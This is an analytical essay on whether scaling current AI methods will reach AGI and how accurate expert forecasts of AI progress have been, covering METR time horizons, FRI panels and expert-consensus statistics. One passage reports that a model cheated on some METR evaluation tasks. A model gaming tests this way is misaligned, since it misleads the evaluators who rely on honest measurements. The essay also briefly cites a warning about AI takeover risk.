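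Another Epoch AI team led by Jaime Sevilla examined electricity and chip supply in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Power supply looked like one of the tightest constraints, but local politics may limit scaling sooner. Constantin reports that in November 2026 US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

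The financial returns on AI are harder to judge. The AI100 panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that its effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, large increases in scale bring only small improvements, so investors might lose patience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the AAAI panel, said the investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced" because no comparable effort had gone into understanding how the systems work. Papert made much the same objection in 1988.

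The shortage has so far changed what developers buy more than it has slowed them. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford HAI, which also houses AI100, reports that capabilities are advancing quickly. Both can be true, because the field can advance with one method while another runs short of resources.

### The leading sceptics and their opponents

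LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted his view with those of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who saw systems that "start to point to AGI", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AGI could come as early as 2026. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, networks that learn to predict what happens in a physical scene.

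LeCun's main argument is that most knowledge of the world never reaches text. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has received some 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times the text used to train the largest language models of early 2024. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI similarly argues that common sense can only come from interaction. LeCun's arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is weak because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and most of those bytes carry nothing new. People born blind also develop ordinary intelligence and common sense with a small fraction of the input. Since they still touch things and act, their example weakens the case for learning from video more than the case for learning from interaction.

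Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), sides with LeCun, although enthusiasts for scaling adopted the argument of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as their guiding principle. Sutton argued there that general methods that exploit growing computing power always end up beating methods built on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called language models a dead end. He argued that they learn what people would say but have no goal in the world, and therefore cannot find out that they were wrong. They also stop learning once training ends.

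Reasoning models are a partial answer to this. A model trained on problems that a proof checker or test suite can mark does have a goal, and it gets a limited form of correction from the world. Sutton's point about learning after training has held up better. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI study also listed continual learning, long-term planning and memory for past episodes as missing abilities. Agents now keep notes in files and read them back, which is useful but does not change what the network has learned.

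Marcus has argued since before the deep learning boom that neural networks generalise well near their training data but badly away from it, and that they need to be combined with symbolic programs. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared a year before GPT-4, and its forecast failed. After models began to write and run code while answering, he described this in July 2025 as an accidental vindication of systems that combine networks and symbols. He is partly right, since an interpreter that executes a program is a symbolic system, and Rossi's proposal for a symbolic checker describes fairly well what a proof checker does for AI mathematics. But Marcus and the AAAI respondents who wanted at least half the work done symbolically mostly expected people to design the combination, whereas in practice the network learned when to call the tool and wrote the program itself.

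Ilya Sutskever, who helped to train the ImageNet network of 2012 and later led research at OpenAI, was for years the best-known believer in scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. As evidence, he said that models did superbly on tests, yet one asked to fix a bug might introduce a second, and when told about the second, bring back the first. He compared them to a student who has practised contest problems for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but is less talented than a classmate who practised for 100. When people took this to mean that progress would stall, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

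Some on the opposing side think nothing essential is missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed in models like ChatGPT. Norvig was also a member of the AI100 panel, which found that scaling was short of data. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating agents, quotes the two and replies that hardly anyone is fully satisfied with a single model, even for programming, and that diminishing returns are a reason to build with many agents. Its evidence for diminishing returns is the scaling laws, which had the same shape throughout the years in which models improved most.

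### Scaling or added methods

At a conference in San Francisco, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told founders and investors that pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, had "genuinely hit a wall". Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* records the remark and the argument that followed. A few months later, in February 2025, OpenAI released the closest thing to a controlled test of the claim.

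GPT-4.5 was a bet on pre-training, with roughly ten times the computing power of GPT-4 and no special training in reasoning. On the 2024 edition of an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, OpenAI reported these scores:

| Model | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | the existing standard model | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | much more pre-training | 36.7% |
| o3-mini | a small model trained to reason at length | 87.3% |

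More pre-training still improved the model, quadrupling its score. But it was an expensive way to get better at mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service within months. If "scaling" means only training a bigger network on more text, the sceptics of early 2025 had a good case, and laboratories acted on it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, computing power spent while answering, and the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent. Todd argued in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and reports that so far they have. Reinforcement learning and computing power spent while answering began as new methods and then became things to scale. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated from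 OpenAI's published curves that reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times the computing power to match the gain from 100 times the reasoning at answer time. By that estimate, the new methods also have steeply diminishing returns. Multiplying their use by thousands was affordable for a while because they started from a very small base.

Whether the sceptics were right therefore depends on how one interprets their claim. The claim that a larger GPT-4 will not become AGI has held up, though hardly any laboratory tried to disprove it. The AAAI question was broader. Reasoning models were already on sale when the society published its results, and a natural reading of "current AI approaches" in March 2025 includes them. Most of the 2026 gains came from extending those approaches, with better scaffolding. On that reading, the usual reasons for the 76 percent's doubt, such as failure on novel puzzles,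 unreliable arithmetic and the inability to find proofs, are out of date.

The conclusion that such scaling is unlikely to yield AGI still stands, partly because it is so hard to test. Minsky and Papert's 1988 conjecture named a procedure, so a large network that worked well could refute it. No result of 2026 could refute the AAAI majority in the same way, because each respondent had their own definition of AGI. Sutskever's and Sutton's versions are easier to test. Sutton's main objection will no longer hold if models keep learning from their work after release and retain what they learn without losing older skills. Both men will have been wrong about scaling if a developer achieves this merely by enlarging present methods, and right if it takes a new idea.

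## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Most sceptical claims about scaling have no date, so nobody can judge whether they were right. Other forecasts about AI gave dates, many of which have passed. The earliest of these came from the founders of symbolic AI, who were far too optimistic.

### Simon and Minsky in the 1960s

In a November 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

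In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. In *Computation* (1967), Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Simon's deadline fell in 1985 and Minsky's, allowing for a long generation, in the 1990s. Programs in the 1990s still could not reliably recognise a dog in a photograph.

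Both men were generalizing from programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles by searching through possible steps. With ten choices at each step, finding a three-step solution takes at most 1,000 tries, but finding a ten-step solution can take ten billion. The programs' success on small problems was therefore weak evidence that they could solve large ones. Minsky made the opposite mistake in 1988, when he and Papert inferred from the difficulties of small neural networks that large ones would fail.

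Simon's 1965 prediction and Rosenblatt's 1958 claims for the perceptron are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general expected. Nobody polled the field in 1965, and people still repeat these quotations because the forecasts turned out so badly. Measuring how well a group forecasts requires collecting all of its forecasts, and setting the rules for scoring them, before the outcomes are known.

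### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

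Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
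|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On Olympiad gold, the experts' forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

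If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply a 1-in-500 chance. But the outcomes were closely linked, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four together. So both groups in the tournament made one large mistake about the pace of progress, which is less damning than four separate ones.

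Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. FRI points out that the questions favoured such rules, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

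Experts do not always underestimate technology. Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

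FRI also checked whether more accurate short-term forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the risk of human extinction, hoping to learn whose views on that risk deserve trust. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

### A test with fifteen problems

FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. The panel's 339 experts are highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

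Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast the best score that any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the 2030 forecast, as FRI reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The question counts the best score so far, so later results can only raise the answer.

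A reader's comment on FRI's post made the result look less dramatic. The problem set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five. When the survey was run, the four leading models had solved one problem each, three different problems in total. A model that solves such problems 20 percent of the time would get five or more right by luck about one time in six. The forecast was still much too low, but the test was too small to measure by how much.

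### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, publishes the measure that now dominates arguments about the pace of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

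chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80 percent, which is a quarter of h if b is 1. Both horizons measure task difficulty in hours of human work, not how long a model can work unattended.

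FRI asked the LEAP panel about the 80 percent horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest on record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was only about 10 percent higher.

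The panel also forecast when a model would reach 8 hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. From the panel's starting point of 1.5 hours, the experts' forecast for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the historical pace, but their forecast for 2030 implies a doubling about every two years. So they expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. They may still be right about a slowdown, but if the historical pace continues from the Mythos figure, a model would reach 8 hours around January 2027.

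People who follow these measurements closely have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend suggested somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a few in case progress was speeding up. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative". The longest measured horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, although the margin of error on the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

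The margin is so wide because METR has few tasks long enough to test the models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In June 2026 it could not give a firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

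METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which follows a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on tasks whose answers a program can check and weaker results on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

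Several statisticians and amateurs have examined the time-horizon measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A model's rise from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Such an error could put the Mythos figure anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours, a range wide enough to affect whether a forecast of 3.4 hours looks accurate.

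A more basic objection is that forecasters are predicting the wrong thing. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from other benchmarks to estimate that the best 80 percent horizon on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. The gap shrinks to 33 times when Naam compares the same models, and the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement. Even so, errors in the human times could not produce a gap nearly that large. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that a long horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's job. The LEAP panel's forecasts were too low on the benchmark, but that doesn't show that the panel underestimated how useful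 AI is.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, FRI asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave 20.4 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent and another quarter gave more than 81 percent.

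A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* The official statement of the problem accepts this kind of breakdown as a solution. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month. In any ordinary sense, AI did within about a year what the median expert had given a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030.

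The forecasts may still score well because of FRI's criteria for resolving them. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with FRI, explained the criteria to Reynolds in the interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. FRI counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The test for "substantially assist" is whether five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

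Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027, reasoning that somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and that forecast is safe. For 2030, a proof published by the end of 2028 could still qualify if the Clay Institute acts promptly, but it took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. At that speed the question would resolve as "no" for 2030, and experts who had given 20 percent would look well calibrated even though the event they thought unlikely had happened four years earlier. The median doesn't show how many of them had read the rules and how many simply doubted that AI could do it.

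Mayland himself gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. His main reason was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland considered whether this was hype and gave it some weight. Hassabis's forecast proved to be good, as a rival company produced the solution about two months later than he had suggested.

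Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also depended on the question. For Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, the community's probability was 40 percent in December 2024 and 38 percent the following November (isinlor, 2020). That question asks who will be first, so slow paperwork matters less. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires a peer-reviewed journal article. Its median forecast in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

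### A survey that got the benchmarks right

Forecasts have not always been too low. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
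| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. The median forecast missed by more than 13 points only once, even though nearly every benchmark changed a great deal. The forecasters' uncertainty was also about right. Those who gave ranges meant them to contain the true result 80 percent of the time, and the ranges did so 70 to 87 percent of the time on the five benchmarks.

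Some of the accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. Forecasts were too low before the announcement and too high after it, and the overall median fell in between. The RE-Bench result comes from five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct one, the usual guess of two- to threefold growth would have given at most $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

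The forecasts of benchmark scores probably succeeded for two reasons. First, a year is too short for a trend to change much. Second, the AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with such views were more willing than the LEAP panel to believe that a score would rise from 2 percent to 40 percent.

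In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, and 23 percent of the experts expected a score of at least 90 percent. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on the fourth and hardest tier, which the forecasting question did not cover.

The AI Digest survey is weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, inferred that date from it in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* but called the inference naive. In the project's figures, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast benchmark scores about equally well. The two groups agreed about the next year's scores but disagreed about what high scores would mean for the rest of the economy.

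Forecasts of change in the physical world have tended to be too high. LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024. Mayland, who allowed for regulators and slow city-by-city expansion, forecast 2.2 percent. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, which is about 0.5 percent of the market using FRI's estimate of 13.6 million trips a day. That share would have to rise fourteenfold within a year or so to meet the experts' forecast, and fourfold to meet Mayland's.

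### Current timelines

No one can yet score forecasts of human-level AI. They differ by decades, partly because each survey defines the milestone in its own way.

| Group | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI authors, autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
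| 421 participants, AI Digest survey for 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is the largest survey of its kind, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2060 estimate from the same team's 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the estimate had moved by only about one year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and such a large shift after one product suggests that the researchers were not relying on a firm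 model of how AI develops.

LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Someone who holds exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), rising to 50 percent by about 2057.

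LEAP's experts have slowly raised their expectations of AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked them to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, and the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel rejects the forecasts of leaders at the main AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

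Some prominent researchers outside those companies expect the danger to come soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Forbes Australia reported both remarks.

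Hinton and Christiano have made forecasts that missed in opposite directions. Hinton overestimated progress when he said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Christiano underestimated progress in a February 2022 bet over the Mathematical Olympiad. He put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at about 8 percent, almost the same as the tournament's experts, while his opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said at least 16 percent. Neither forecast is much evidence about a takeover, which is a different kind of event, and a warning of "high risk" can't be scored because it gives no probability. Christiano's warning does have a three-year limit, which makes it easier to check than Minsky's "generation".

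### How wording moves the answers

Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to forecast either when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, or when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two milestones should fall at about the same time, but the median forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year difference in wording is much larger than the shift in the median after ChatGPT arrived. Perhaps people asked about occupations picture a nurse or a judge and see obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

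The format of the answer can matter even more. In a study that FRI published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. Others gave it as "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people evidently have no settled probability for such an event and rely on the format for guidance.

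FRI gives two definitions of AGI in its account of its 2026 survey. The question used the 90 percent standard, while a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's definition is stricter because it compares AI with the best people, but looser because it allows more exceptions.

LEAP's best-known result has drawn the most criticism. FRI wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to the published summary, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at most things, and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. But the panel had answered a different question, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030.

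The share of a panel expected to call AI progress rapid is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Another sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. Both should predict a 23 percent share of the votes, although the first sees no chance of rapid progress. FRI accepted the point and in December 2025 rewrote the result as a forecast of the panel's votes.

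The other complaint was that the slow scenario assumes too much progress, leaving no option for experts who expected less. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A member of the LEAP team answered that panelists were choosing the best match, so those who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level of progress.

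Events have since exposed another difficulty, because each scenario combines abilities that can arrive at very different times. In the slow scenario, AI "systems rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". AI had passed that level in mathematics by the autumn of 2026, when AI agents did in 88 hours what people had failed to do for decades, a result that fits the rapid scenario. But the same scenarios still require household robots that can make coffee and clean up afterward, and the rapid one requires them to fix plumbing too. A panelist who has to pick one scenario in December 2030 may have to decide whether mathematics or housework counts for more.

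## How much weight a majority of experts deserves

Experts may agree that a method has reached its limit because it has, or because none of them has thought of a way past it. An outsider who knows only that they agree can't tell which. Their agreement is still some evidence that the limit is real, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much.

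Suppose an outsider gives a method an even chance of being able to do a certain job. Suppose also that a majority of experts says "it cannot" 80 percent of the time when the method can't do the job, and 50 percent of the time when it can. Both percentages are invented, but the 50 percent isn't far-fetched, since a solution that nobody has found yet looks just like one that doesn't exist.

If there were 1,000 such methods and half of them worked, the experts would reject 400 of the 500 that didn't work and 250 of the 500 that did. Of the 650 rejected methods, 250 would work, which is 38 percent. An outsider who hears that the experts rejected a method should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it works from 50 percent to only 38 percent.

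The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two percentages, here 80 to 50, or 1.6. If a majority would reject a working method only 1 percent of the time, the experts would reject 400 bad methods and 5 good ones, and the chance that a rejected method works would be about 1 percent. The claim that perceptrons of limited order can't compute parity is like this second case, because anyone can check the proof and a mistake would have been found long ago. The claim that layered networks had no future was much closer to the first example. Nobody in 1969 had a dependable way to train them, so most researchers would have been pessimistic whether or not one was possible.

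### Why a hundred opinions can count as three

A majority of experts is much weaker evidence than it would be if each expert judged independently. Suppose each expert is right about such questions 60 percent of the time, and 76 out of 100 say "it cannot". If they judged independently, each "cannot" would multiply the odds in favour of the limit by 1.5 and each "can" would divide them by 1.5. The margin of 52 votes would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵², or about 1.4 billion. No survey justifies that much confidence, so the experts' judgments must be far from independent.

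Experts in one field read the same textbooks, know the same published failures and often depend on the same funders. Part of each expert's error is therefore private and part is common to them all. Averaging many opinions cancels the private errors and leaves the common one as it was. If s is the share of the error (measured as variance) that all the experts have in common, n opinions are worth

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

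independent ones.

| Opinions collected | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With 30 percent in common, a hundred experts count as about three independent ones, and asking another 900 adds almost nothing. Counting the 76-to-24 vote as about three independent votes reduces the factor from 1.4 billion to roughly 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds for cases like this in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

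Usually nobody knows how strongly experts' opinions are correlated. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin's *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2023) studies someone who understands each source of information separately but doesn't know how the sources depend on one another. This person wants the best result that can be guaranteed under the worst possible dependence. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best strategy is to follow a single source and ignore the others. An official deciding whether to fund a method that either will or won't work faces such a decision. The advice is extreme, because real advisers are seldom related in the worst possible way, and more complicated decisions justify using more sources. But it supports many good funders' habit of finding the best-informed person and going through their reasons instead of taking a poll.

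Experiments can also share a source of error. By 1966 Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute had both failed to train more than one layer, and Rosenblatt had no dependable method either. All three groups built their machines from on-off units, which give a training method no slope to follow. Much of the evidence against layered networks therefore came from one shared design choice rather than three independent failures.

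### How a field can stop looking

Researchers can correct their mistakes about a method only if someone keeps using it. Philosophers of science study this with the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." In it, a gambler faces two machines with different chances of paying out and learns about a machine only by playing it.

Suppose the established method in some field is known to succeed 5 times in 10, and a new one truly succeeds 6 times in 10. Researchers try the new method ten times. The chance that it succeeds four times or fewer, and so looks worse than the old one, is 17 percent. If everyone then goes back to the old method, the trials stop and nobody learns that the new one is better. The opposite mistake doesn't last, because researchers who overrate a bad new method keep using it until they notice how often it fails.

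In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman used a version by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which players also see some of one another's results. In his introductory example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only C and D think it is probably better, so only they try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. The chance that both would get such a result is 16 percent. When all four share what they found, even D's estimate falls to 46 percent, so none of them still thinks the new treatment is probably better. If D had not heard about C's result, D's estimate would have been 56 percent,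 and D would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in which each researcher saw only the results of certain colleagues. Groups arranged in a ring, where everyone had two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took far longer. When the old method was the better one, every group settled on it, however its members communicated.

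A group can also stay divided for long enough if its members are stubborn. In a 2010 version of his model, Zollman added researchers whose strong initial beliefs keep them working on a method after a few bad results. Isolation and stubbornness together do harm, because the group may then never agree. Groups benefit from temporary disagreement, which Zollman called transient diversity.

The claim that scientists might do better by talking less attracted a lot of attention, and Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) responded in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by rerunning the simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's original runs, the two methods succeeded 50 and 50.1 percent of the time. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared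 from 52.5 percent. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers, groups that shared everything found the better method in 99.1 percent of runs, and rings found it in all of them. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything.

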